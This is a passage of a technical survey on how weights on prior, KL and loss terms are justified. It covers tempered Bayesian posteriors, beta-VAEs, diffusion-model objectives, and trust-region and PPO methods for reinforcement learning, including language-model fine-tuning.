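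A bad classifier then has a perfect record on m examples with probability (1 − L′)^m, and naming the first such classifier takes about −m · log₂(1 − L′) bits. Let L* be the error rate of the best classifier. Listing its errors takes about m · H(L*) bits, where H(L*) = −L* log₂ L* − (1 − L*) log₂(1 − L*) is the binary entropy. The lucky classifier wins if λ times the first number is smaller than the second, which means

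L′ < 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ)

For λ up to 1 this is also the worst that can happen, because Zhu and Srebro prove that no prior and no data distribution lead to a higher error in the limit. Above 1 the most dangerous competitor has some training errors, since a perfect record now costs too much to name, and the formula is more complicated. For L* = 0.1, where H(L*) is 0.469, the curve gives these values:

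| λ | Worst-case error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| growing with m, but more slowly than m / log m | 0.10 |

At λ = 1, the error can nearly triple, but it stays better than guessing for any L* below one half. Below λ = H(L*), here 0.469, the error can be worse than guessing, and it can approach 100% if λ shrinks towards zero as the data grow. No fixed λ guarantees the best error rate. A λ above 10m, where m is the number of examples, can make the rule ignore the data and return a classifier barely better than guessing. What happens between m / log m and 10m is an open question.

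These are worst cases over all problems, and a fixed multiplier can be enough for a particular one. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time and every other one 20%, then λ = 2 eventually finds the best classifier, because 20% is above the 17% in the table. But nobody knows in advance how close the other classifiers' error rates are to the best one's.

### Linear regression with too many easy points

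Endless lists of bits are rather artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They generated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/40. Using standard priors, the learner had to work out which of 50 or 100 candidate inputs mattered. In a second version, they replaced about half of the data points, chosen by coin flip, with points where every input and the outcome were exactly zero. The remaining points had twice the noise variance, which kept the average at 1/40. The model still contained the right line and the right average noise, and was wrong only in assuming equal noise at every point.

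Ordinary Bayes did very well on the first kind of data. On the second kind, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs. Up to 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50, whereas the extra candidates did no harm on the first kind of data. The team's SafeBayes method, which picks η from the data, selected values well below one. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as on the first kind of data, which is about as well as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information.

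The easy points cause harm through the average over models. Many wiggly curves, each with a small noise variance, can all pass through zero but disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, so it imitates the uneven noise that no single model can express. It can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model, even though most of the curves in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It also limits their case for a smaller η, because they say that anyone who only wants forecasts with low log loss can keep η = 1.

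The quantity A(η) explains the repair. For a wrong model, it is computed by comparing each hypothesis with the best one available instead of the truth, and averaging over the real data. A(η) equals one at η = 0, falls at an initial rate equal to the gap in KL divergence between the two hypotheses, and later rises. It returns to one at η = 1 if the model is correct, but may do so much earlier if the model is wrong.

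The regression example is simple enough to calculate. Let the best line have noise variance σ², let the real noise at the hard points be 2σ², and consider a curve that passes through the easy point but is off by g at some other input. At that input the average is

exp((g²/σ²) · (η² − η/2))

This is below one only if η is below 1/2. If the noise variance were σ² everywhere, the exponent would be (g²/2σ²) · (η² − η), and any η below 1 would work. Competitors that also change the noise variance need an even smaller η. In a variant with polynomials, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4.

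Wu and Martin describe the same repair as a change of model. For each h, they multiply the true distribution by (p_h/p_best)^η. If A(η) is at most one for every h, the products form a legitimate model, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. This model contains the true distribution, and its ordinary posterior is the posterior with exponent η. Nobody can write the model down, because it includes the unknown true distribution, but it shows why a small enough η removes the failure.

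The evidence from regression is weaker than the proof for classification. In the published version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) stress that experiments with finitely many inputs can't show that a failure is permanent. The 2014 version calls the data "evilly chosen", and one common prior performed well until the share of easy points went up. But the 2017 version also cites work by De Heide in which SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary Bayes on several real datasets. The supplementary material explains that a smaller η does not help when the prior puts too little probability near the best hypothesis, or when the user cares about a different kind of error from the one the model measures.

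### Does an exponent other than one still give coherent updates?

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, partly answer an objection a Bayesian might raise, that raising the likelihood to a power breaks the logic of updating. They require that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as updating on both together. Multiplying the prior by exp(−η · loss) meets this requirement at any fixed η because the losses add. They also prove that, among a broad family of penalties for moving away from the prior, only the KL divergence meets it.

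Bissiri and colleagues are mainly interested in losses that don't come from a probability model. For example, someone who wants to learn about a median can use the distance |θ − x| as the loss. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres makes this loss a hundred times larger, so a weight of one has no special status and the user has to choose the weight. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, however, they treat the scale as already fixed. Their argument shows that a tempered posterior is coherent in this sense, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the ordinary posterior.

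*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that, with a fixed prior, such an update produces a Bayesian belief only if exp(−η · loss) is a likelihood, apart from a factor that depends only on the data. The tempered likelihood of a coin flip fails this condition. At η = 1/2, heads get √p and tails get √(1 − p). These values already sum to one when p is 0 or 1, so no such factor can rescale them, but at p = 1/2 they sum to 1.41.

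Outside that case, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the distribution as a decision rule, a sensible way to hedge given a loss and a default. The rule can be optimal and consistent over time, but its probabilities are no longer degrees of belief, and its normalising constant can't be used as evidence for one model over another. So with a fixed η below 1, the order of updating still doesn't affect the result, but the posterior loses part of its meaning.

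### Constants and schedules

Some guarantees hold over a range of fixed weights. Updating is coherent at every positive η. If the model is correct, convergence holds at every fixed η below 1, provided the prior puts enough probability near the truth. If the model is wrong, the range may be narrower, and its upper end depends on the unknown true distribution.

A guarantee about log loss holds without any assumption about the data. The ordinary Bayesian mixture gives any dataset at least the probability p_h(data) times the prior of h, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each of them. When the mixture forecasts each observation from the previous ones, its total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most L(h) bits. For η between 0 and 1 the bound becomes L(h)/η, so for a hypothesis with a 20-bit description the excess is at most 20 bits at η = 1 and 40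 at η = 1/2. The proof uses the inequality average(p_h) ≥ (average(p_h^η))^(1/η), which reverses above η = 1, so the proof no longer works there.

Reaching the best classifier in every problem is different, because it needs a schedule. Zhu and Srebro prove that the expected error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

1/λ + λ · (L(h*) + log₂ m)/m + √(log₂³ m / m)

where the constant depends on L* and grows as L* approaches one half. The first term falls as λ rises and the second increases. They balance when λ is the square root of m/(L(h*) + log₂ m). If the best classifier has a 100-bit description, this is about 9 for 10,000 examples and about 91 for a million. Up to logarithmic factors, it is the same square-root rate at which γ grows in the PAC-Bayes bound of Germain and colleagues whose margin goes to zero.

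A grid search finds one value of λ for one dataset. If someone finds that λ = 9 works well on 10,000 examples and keeps it for a million, the first term no longer shrinks, and they lose the guarantee of reaching the best error rate. The constant may still do well on that problem. Running a new search at each sample size might follow the right schedule, but the theorem covers a λ set in advance, so this procedure would need its own proof.

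A schedule also conflicts with coherent updating. Suppose η is 1/√m. The likelihood's exponent is then 1/10 after 100 examples and 1/20 after 400. The learner can't get the new posterior by multiplying the old one by a factor for the 300 new examples, because the first 100 now count half as much as before.

Grünwald and Langford show that one can also avoid choosing a multiplier. Their alternative picks the classifier with the smallest value of

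training error + √((ln(1/prior) + ln m)/(2m))

and they prove that it approaches the best error rate. In the example with 1,000 examples, and a prior probability of 1/10 for the good classifier, that classifier scores about 0.20 + 0.07. The lucky one scores 0 + 0.47 and loses. This rule gives up the code-length interpretation altogether, since the square root of a number of bits is not the length of any message.

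### The direction of the change

All of the theorems in this section favour giving the prior a weight above one, but people who train deep networks usually give it a weight below one, as in the examples that Wenzel and colleagues list. The results on two-part codes and SafeBayes show that one is not always the right weight, but they can't justify a cold posterior.

Zhang's linear regressions showed that whether to raise or lower the weight depends on whether the model assumes too much noise or too little. The same is true for intervals. If the true noise variance is four times the assumed one, a 95% posterior interval for a mean contains the true value only 67% of the time in large samples, and setting η = 1/4 restores 95% coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen's finding that a smaller η helps a posterior that overfits is therefore compatible with Zhang's account of underfitting.

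Worst-case theorems protect against overfitting under the least favourable prior, and a particular prior can do much better. Zhu and Srebro cite an example by Manoj and Srebro (2023), who measured a classifier's description length by the shortest program that computes it. They studied the rule that takes the shortest program with no training errors, which is the limit as λ goes to zero. With L* = 0.1, its error is at most about 0.28 in the limit, whereas the worst prior allows an error of nearly 1. If network training similarly favours simple functions, a very small weight on the prior could be harmless.

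Clean labels also help, but not much when λ is very small. If the best classifier is wrong on one example in a thousand, the worst-case limiting error rate is about 8% at λ = 0.1 and above 99.9% at λ = 1/1,000. Networks trained with comparable weights do not have such high error rates, so their accuracy must come from properties of the prior, the data or the training procedure that these theorems leave out.

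## The view that a reweighted bound is an exact bound for a different model

A reweighted objective can sometimes be interpreted as a different model's ordinary ELBO, in which the weight is one. Every theorem about ELBOs then applies to that model, and tuning the weight amounts to choosing a model. This interpretation is exact for one common kind of variational autoencoder. It fails for those with other decoders, and for diffusion models it holds only under conditions that many popular losses don't meet.

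### How far the objective moves from the likelihood

For a data point x, hidden variables z and an encoder distribution q, the β-weighted objective is

J = (expected log p(x | z) under q) − β · KL(q, prior)

At β = 1 this is the ELBO, which falls short of log p(x) by KL(q, posterior). Any other weight subtracts a further (β − 1) · KL(q, prior), so

log p(x) − J = KL(q, posterior) + (β − 1) · KL(q, prior)

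For β above 1, the lower bound gets looser as q moves away from the prior. For β below 1, J is greater than log p(x), and so no longer a lower bound, when (1 − β) · KL(q, prior) exceeds KL(q, posterior). A more accurate encoder makes this more likely because it reduces KL(q, posterior).

For example, let z be standard normal, let x given z be normal with mean z and variance 1, and suppose x = 2. Then x has marginal variance 2, and log p(x) = −2.27. The posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/2, and its KL divergence from the prior is 0.597. If q is this posterior, J is −4.06 at β = 4, which is a valid but loose bound. At β = 0.1, J is −1.73, which is above the log-likelihood. An encoder that always returns the prior gives J = −3.42 at every β, so a small β doesn't break the bound for every q.

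### A Gaussian decoder absorbs the weight

Many autoencoders for images use a decoder that outputs a mean m(z) and assumes normal noise with a fixed variance C. The log-likelihood is then −‖x − m(z)‖²/(2C) plus a constant. Dividing J by β gives

−(expected ‖x − m(z)‖² under q)/(2βC) − KL(q, prior) + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary ELBO of an autoencoder with noise variance βC. Kim and Lee (2024) show in *Beta-Sigma VAE* that the gradients of the two objectives differ only by the factor β, which a change of learning rate can compensate for. Training with β = 4 and C = 1 is therefore the same as training with β = 1 and C = 4.

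The table continues the example with x = 2, now with the best q at each weight:

| β | Best q | KL(q, prior) | J | log p(x) if the noise variance is β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | mean 0.40, variance 0.80 | 0.09 | −2.97 | −2.12 |
| 1 | mean 1.00, variance 0.50 | 0.60 | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| 0.1 | mean 1.82, variance 0.09 | 2.40 | −1.22 | −2.78 |

In each row, the best q is the exact Bayesian posterior of the model with noise variance β, so the guarantee about the optimum survives in full for that model. However, J rises from top to bottom while the log-likelihood of the corresponding model falls, because J leaves out the constant that changes with β.

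This reading also explains some familiar effects of changing β. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, points out that a large β amounts to assuming noisy data, so the encoder's distributions for different images widen and overlap. Where they overlap, the best output is a blurred, weighted average of the images. In an illustration Allen takes from Rezende and Viola (2018), every data point at β = 60 is reconstructed as the dataset's average. A small β has the opposite effect. Once the assumed noise is smaller than the spread of the data, noise alone can't account for the data, and the decoder has to use the hidden variables.

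An exact ELBO can stay below the log-likelihood even as the noise variance goes to zero, which is what a very small β amounts to here. *Embrace the Gap* proves this for encoders that treat the hidden variables as independent, assuming an invertible decoder and as many hidden variables as data dimensions. In this limit, the ELBO tends to the log-likelihood minus a penalty, which is zero only if changes in different hidden variables move the output in perpendicular directions. If one variable moves a two-dimensional output along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1), the penalty is ½ log 2, or about 0.35. So a small β can also favour some decoders over others, though no more than the ordinary ELBO of the low-noise model does.

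### One network with many likelihoods

If only the product βC affects training, β and C have no separate meaning, and a paper that reports β without C hasn't specified its model. Kim and Lee found that this causes confusion. A typical implementation minimises the plain squared error plus β times the KL term, which corresponds to C = 1/2. To report a likelihood, some researchers use a variance of 1/2 and others use β/2. According to Kim and Lee, papers whose images look about equally good report log-likelihoods from minus one million to plus one million.

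A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose the average squared error per value is 0.01. With a noise variance of 1/2, the reconstruction part of the log-likelihood is about −7,200. With a variance of 0.01 it is about +10,900. The network and its outputs are the same in both cases. (Positive values are possible because these are densities.)

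Anyone who defends the weight β by saying that it changes the model should therefore report likelihoods for the model with variance βC, since training fitted that model.

### Decoders that do not absorb the weight

The Gaussian argument generalises in an obvious way. Dividing J by β replaces the likelihood p(x | z) with p(x | z)^(1/β), and Allen concludes that the β-weighted objective is simply the ELBO of a different likelihood model, adding in a footnote that its value is wrong unless one renormalises that likelihood. For other decoders the missing normaliser can affect more than the value. Let c(z) be the sum, or integral, of p(x | z)^(1/β) over all possible x. Then

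J/β = (ELBO of the renormalised model) + (expected log c(z) under q)

As with tempered regression, c is constant under normal noise of fixed variance, so it doesn't affect training, but it varies for black-and-white pixels. If the decoder gives a pixel probability r of being white, that pixel contributes a factor of r^(1/β) + (1 − r)^(1/β). At β = 4, this factor is 1 when the decoder is certain and 1.68 when r = 1/2. The extra term therefore rewards undecided pixels by up to ln 1.68 ≈ 0.52 each, or up to about 408 over the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit.

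A one-pixel example shows that training does not fit the renormalised model. Suppose the pixel is white in 90% of images and the hidden variables carry no information about it. The KL term is then zero, so J is the expected log-likelihood, and the best r is 0.9 at every β. At β = 4, raising 0.9 and 0.1 to the power 1/4 and renormalising gives white a probability of 0.63. Maximising the renormalised model's ELBO would have made that probability 0.9.

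For a fixed decoder, the argument holds if we move c(z) into the prior, as Zhang does for tempered posteriors. The best q is then the posterior of a proper model. But the new prior's normalising constant changes with the decoder's parameters, so the decoder is not trained on that model's ELBO, even though the encoder has an exact Bayesian target.

Reweighting can still leave a valid lower bound, but which model it applies to depends on β. For discrete data and β below 1, c(z) is never above 1, so J/β is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the renormalised model. For β above 1, J is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the original model.

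A Gaussian decoder that learns its variance has the same problem, since its normaliser changes during training. Kim and Lee use this to separate the two settings. They set the variance to its best value for the current errors and then vary β. On photographs of faces, β = 1 gave the best average lower bound on the test log-likelihood, 14,384, against 13,205 at β = 10. Image quality was better at β = 10, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 73.7, against 90.8 at β = 1. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The results for handwritten digits followed the same pattern.

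Their formula sets the variance for each image from the error on that same image, which a real decoder wouldn't have in advance, so the likelihood figures are more useful as comparisons than as absolute values. Still, the experiment shows that the best β for image quality can differ from 1 even when the noise variance is already well chosen, so a hidden change of variance doesn't explain the gain in quality.

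### Rate and distortion

An interpretation from information theory works for any decoder and treats the autoencoder as a lossy compression system. Kim and Lee trace it to several papers, including *Fixing a Broken ELBO* by Alemi and colleagues (2018). The *rate* is KL(q, prior), which is roughly how much information the hidden variables carry about x. The *distortion* is the negative expected log-likelihood, which is large when the reconstruction is poor. J is then −(distortion + β · rate).

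The ordinary ELBO depends only on the sum of rate and distortion. A model with rate 0 and distortion 100 has the same ELBO as one with rate 30 and distortion 70, although the hidden variables of the first carry no information about the input. When the rate is multiplied by β = 1/2, the second model has the lower loss (85 versus 100), and with β = 2 the first does (100 versus 130). On a smooth trade-off curve, training settles at the point where one more unit of rate would reduce the distortion by β units.

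Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, quantify this trade-off. They rescale the hidden variables so that distances between them match distances between images. For a squared-error loss, the encoder's noise then has variance β/2 in every dimension, which agrees with βC at C = 1/2. When β/2 is much smaller than the variance of the data, halving β lets each hidden dimension carry approximately half a bit more information.

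On this reading, β isn't part of any probability model. It expresses how much detail the user wants to keep, so a value other than one needs no justification, but J no longer gives any particular information about the likelihood. The user can still get a guaranteed lower bound on the log-likelihood by computing the ELBO at weight one after training. In the example with x = 2, this ELBO is −2.69 for the q trained at β = 4 and −3.38 for the q trained at β = 0.1. Both are valid lower bounds on the log-likelihood, which is −2.27.

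### Diffusion models and the simple loss

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To train the model, we mix an image x with random noise ε and train a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The time t runs from 0, where the image is almost clean, to 1, where the mixture is almost all noise. Let s be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as t rises.

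Diffusion models have an ELBO too, and in the limit of infinitely many steps its negative is, up to a constant,

½ × (integral over s of the expected squared error in the predicted noise)

so every value of s counts equally. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) got better-looking images from a simpler loss, which draws t at random and averages the squared error with no further factor. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that this amounts to multiplying the error at each s by a weight w(s), equal to the density with which training visits that noise level. With the widely used "cosine" schedule, w(s) is proportional to 1/cosh(s/2). This weight is highest when signal and noise are equally strong, and at s = 6 or s = −6 it has fallen to a tenth of its peak.

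The theorem assumes a constant weight, but here the weight varies with the noise level. Kingma and Gao prove that a weight that never decreases as the noise increases still gives an ELBO, but for noisy images rather than the original ones.

Three steps are enough to show the idea. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the KL divergences between the true and the modelled denoising steps, from the cleanest to the noisiest. The negative ELBO is k₁ + k₂ + k₃, up to a constant. Give the steps weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and regroup:

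0.2k₁ + 0.5k₂ + k₃ = 0.2(k₁ + k₂ + k₃) + 0.3(k₂ + k₃) + 0.5k₃

The first bracket is the loss for clean images. The second is the loss for slightly noisy images, which the model produces without the last step, and k₃ alone is the loss for very noisy ones. The coefficients 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 sum to one, so the weighted loss is the expected loss if one picks a noise level at random with these probabilities, adds that much noise to the image, and trains on the result.

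The full proof does the same with infinitely many steps. Let L(t) be the KL divergence between the true noising process from time t to 1, for a given image, and the model's distribution over the same noisy images. Moving t slightly towards zero adds the KL divergence of one more denoising step. In the limit, L falls with t at a rate of half the expected squared error times the speed at which s falls. The weighted loss is therefore the integral of −w · dL/dt, and integration by parts turns it into

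(integral of L · dw/dt) + w(0) · L(0) − w(1) · L(1)

Here w(0) and w(1) are the weights at times 0 and 1, and the last term doesn't depend on the trainable parameters. If w never decreases with t and is scaled so that w(1) = 1, then dw/dt, together with a point mass of size w(0) at time zero, is a probability distribution over t. Apart from that last term, the weighted loss is the average of L(t) under this distribution. L(t) equals the expected negative ELBO of the image with noise level t, minus the entropy of the added noise. Training can't change that entropy, so minimising the weighted loss is the same as maximising the average ELBO of noisy images. The network receives the noise level as an input, so it can still be used to generate clean images.

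### Curves that rise and fall

The simple loss with a cosine schedule does not satisfy the condition, because its weight falls again at high noise. Kingma and Gao list several other popular losses that fail for the same reason. Losses that do satisfy it include a common form of flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, and "v-prediction" with a cosine schedule, in which the network predicts a combination of image and noise.

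With weights of 0.2, 1 and 0.5, the regrouped sum has coefficients of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.5. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, describe the consequence as minimising the ELBO at some noise levels when one should be maximising it. Because of the negative coefficient, the loss can no longer be interpreted as an ELBO of noisy images. However, that coefficient applies to one bracket of the regrouped sum, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ all still have positive weights, so a better prediction at any single noise level, with the others unchanged, still lowers the loss.

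Kingma and Gao also tested monotonic weightings on ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels. With the same network and sampler, replacing the cosine weighting with a monotonic one improved the FID from 1.85 to 1.68 at the best of five settings, while the worst setting gave 1.94. EDM, another well-known weighting, scored 1.43 both in its original form and after they flattened it to make it monotonic. At 512 by 512 pixels, a new weighting and training schedule improved a strong earlier model from 3.54 to 2.99, but that model's weighting was already monotonic, so monotonicity doesn't explain this gain. The experiments show that a weighting can meet the theorem's condition with little or no loss of quality. They don't show that the condition is what makes the images good, and the plain ELBO meets it too.

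### Better bounds, for models nobody can run

Shi and Titsias (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, object that Kingma and Gao's theorem doesn't explain why ELBOs of noisy images should train a better network. They keep the images clean and change the diffusion model, replacing its final denoising steps, the ones nearest the clean image, with the true distribution of clean images given a noisy one. The resulting hybrid has its own ELBO. They prove that each additional replacement raises this ELBO, averaged over the data, by the expected KL divergence between the true denoising step and the modelled one it replaces.

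A weighted sum of the hybrids' ELBOs reproduces the reweighted loss. In the three-step example, k₂ + k₃ is now the trainable part of the loss for a hybrid that performs the last step perfectly. The algebra is the same as Kingma and Gao's, and the weight must again never decrease as the noise grows.

This version applies to any noising process, including masked diffusion, which hides pixels instead of blurring them and trains a network to fill them in. Shi and Titsias carried several weightings over to this setting and also tried a "simple" one, which removes the ELBO's time-dependent factor and leaves the plain prediction loss on hidden pixels. They trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels:

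| Weighting | Non-decreasing with noise? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | Yes (flat) | 6.84 |
| Cosine noise-prediction | No | 11.14 |
| EDM | Nearly | 4.42 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 3.91 |
| Flow matching | Yes | 3.43 |
| Simple | Yes | 2.96 |
| Simple, larger network | Yes | 1.92 |

The first six rows use a network of 204 million parameters and the last uses 324 million. The best result was a record for masked diffusion on this dataset, but worse than the 1.36 that the original EDM model reached with ordinary noise.

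The differences are large, and the clearly non-monotonic weighting did worst. But the same weighting works well for ordinary diffusion, where Kingma and Gao's baseline reached 1.85 with it, so violating the condition isn't always harmful. In the masked setting, its weight peaks when half the pixels are hidden and falls to a fifth of the peak when 99% are, which may leave the network poorly trained for the start of generation. Shi and Titsias also measured image quality instead of likelihood, so the table provides little evidence about how tight the bounds are.

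A more basic limit is that the improved bounds apply only to the hybrids, which nobody can sample from because their perfect final steps require the unknown distribution of real images. The bounds don't apply to the actual generator, which uses the trained network at every step. Nobody can compute the bounds either, because their additive constant also depends on the true distribution. Tightness alone is also a poor guide to choosing the weighting, since the tightest bound belongs to the hybrid with every step replaced, which has nothing left to train. Shi and Titsias therefore say the weighted sum must include the less improved bounds, so that the network learns to denoise at every noise level.

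A different guarantee survives for the model people actually run, even if the weighting curve isn't monotonic. At each noise level, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the noise given the noisy image. A network flexible enough to reach that optimum at every level separately would do so under any positive weighting. The weighting matters because real networks are limited and have to trade accuracy at one noise level against accuracy at another.

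The weighted loss also gives a loose upper bound on the unweighted loss. No denoising step has a negative loss, so the total unweighted loss is at most the weighted loss divided by the smallest weight. In the three-step example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, that is a factor of five. For the sigmoid curve that did best in Kingma and Gao's tests with the noise-prediction network, the weight at s = 10 is about 1/3,000 of its maximum. If the range of noise levels used in training ends there, the unweighted loss could be up to about 3,000 times the weighted loss.

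## The view that the weight should be set by results

A fourth group of researchers treats derivations as a guide to which terms belong in an objective, and uses measured performance to set each term's weight. They do not look for a theorem to fit the weight in use. The case for this view is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a well-known proof requires a weight far too large to be practical, and methods without it became standard.

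### A weight that allows almost no movement

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor d makes a reward t steps ahead count d^t times as much as one now. At d = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The advantage of an action is the change in expected total reward from taking that action once and otherwise following the current policy.

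Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on how much harm one update of a policy can do. Nobody has data from the new policy before the update, so they estimate its reward from the states that the old policy visits. The estimate is the old policy's reward plus the advantages of the actions that the new policy would choose in those states. It ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states, and the bound subtracts a penalty for this:

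reward of new policy ≥ estimate − C · (largest KL divergence from old to new policy in any state)

C = 4Ad/(1 − d)²

Here A is the largest absolute advantage. If the policy does not change, the right side equals the old policy's reward. Any update that raises the right side above that value therefore improves the true reward. Repeating such updates gives a sequence of policies that never gets worse. The inequality holds for every pair of policies and for any weight of C or more.

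At d = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A. To see how restrictive this is, take a task with two actions that have no effect on later states. One always earns +1 and the other −1. The old policy picks each half the time, so its expected total is 0, and the best possible total is 100. The advantages are +1 and −1, which makes A equal to 1. If the new policy picks the good action with probability 0.5 + x, the estimate rises by 200x and the KL divergence is about 2x². The bound then guarantees a gain of at least

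200x − 79,200x²

which is largest at x = 0.00126. The update that maximises the bound moves the good action from 50% to 50.13%.

Schulman and colleagues said they didn't use C because the steps would be very small. Their practical method, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 for simulated robots. In the two-action task, this limit lets the probability of the good action rise from 50% to 57%. The bound then guarantees only that the total reward won't fall by more than about 380, but in this task it can't fall by more than 100 anyway. TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over states instead of the largest, because nobody can check every state. Its theory doesn't account for errors in the estimated advantages.

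The experiments favoured the limit over a fixed penalty weight. The team compared TRPO with a similar method that used a fixed weight, after searching for that method's best setting. The fixed weight worked on the two easier tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, while TRPO solved all of them. There is less evidence for using the average KL divergence instead of the largest. The team could run the version with the largest divergence only on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO.

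Theory later caught up with part of this. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average divergence, and with it a limit on how much reward one update can lose:

√(2δ) · d · a/(1 − d)²

where δ is the limit on the average KL divergence and a is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. They describe the choice of trust region as heuristic until then. In the two-action task with δ = 0.01, though, the possible loss is about 200, which is again more than the reward can fall. Achiam and colleagues also set aside their own guaranteed update because its steps would be too small.

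### From TRPO to PPO

TRPO is complicated to implement, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted something simpler. They considered going back to a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy, but found it hard to choose one weight that worked across tasks, or even throughout a single training run. Their main method, PPO, has no KL term. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, the objective increases as the probability of a good action rises by up to 20%, but not beyond that.

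PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped estimate, but that estimate may be higher than the new policy's true reward. TRPO and PPO both use the estimate and try to keep the new policy close to the old one, but they drop the penalty that made the estimate a lower bound on the true reward. They therefore lose the guarantee that every update is an improvement.

The team compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

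| Method | Best average score | Range over the settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| KL penalty, weight adjusted during training | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed weight from 0.3 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Neither | −0.39 | – |

This is good evidence that some restraint is necessary, but weaker evidence for clipping in particular, since the worst clipping range did no better than a well-chosen penalty. The exact penalty weight mattered surprisingly little, with scores between 0.69 and 0.72 for weights from 1 to 10. This objective averages over steps instead of summing them, so at d = 0.99 the theorem's weight would be 396 times the largest advantage.

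### Language models and the infinite constant

Training a language model usually involves no discounting, so d = 1 and C is infinite. The best x in the two-action task is (1 − d)/(8d), which shrinks to zero as d approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same expression for the radius of TRPO's trust region, with distance measured by total variation, the amount of probability that an update moves. At d = 1 the radius is zero, so the classical theory does not allow the policy to change at all. The paper adds that this does not rule out other ways of stabilising training.

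Bounds for texts of limited length avoid the infinity. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive one whose penalty is

2RT(T − 1) · V²

where R is the largest possible reward, T is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), and V is the most probability that the update moves at any one token. The penalty grows with the square of the length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out a case with 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound allows the estimate to be wrong by 1,677. Their own tighter bounds bring this down to between 4 and 8, which is a large improvement but still several times the largest possible reward.

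Li and colleagues also show why an average can't replace the maximum divergence. Suppose two policies have a KL divergence of 1 after one rare opening and agree everywhere else. As the opening gets rarer, the average goes to zero while the maximum stays at 1.

Even so, PPO became the usual method for fine-tuning language models, and this success is the best argument for letting results set the weight. But the results came from particular tasks, and a rule that works on simulated robots may not suit a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that PPO measures the size of an update using only the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip the update,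 although 19 points have moved.

They replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence at each token. On competition mathematics, training was more stable and reached higher accuracy than with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a version of PPO that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same question. The theorem was useful for identifying the quantity to control, but its constant was useless, and the user still has to choose the threshold.

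### The weight as the price of a budget

Limiting each update doesn't limit the total change, because many small updates can add up to a large change. Language-model training therefore often adds a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. The theorem doesn't specify the penalty's weight, β.

One can choose a distance from the reference policy instead. Take the best policy at some β, and let K be its KL divergence from the reference policy. No policy within distance K can have a higher expected reward, because its penalty would be no larger and it would have been the best policy at that β. Every β therefore corresponds to a limit K on the distance, and β is the amount of reward that the last unit of distance has to add.

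For example, suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. KL divergences calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats.

| β | Correct answers under the best policy | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

A larger budget would not help here, because a policy that gives only correct answers can be as close as log 10, or 2.30 nats. A distance is easier to reuse with a different reward than the weight β is, because β scales with the reward and distances do not.

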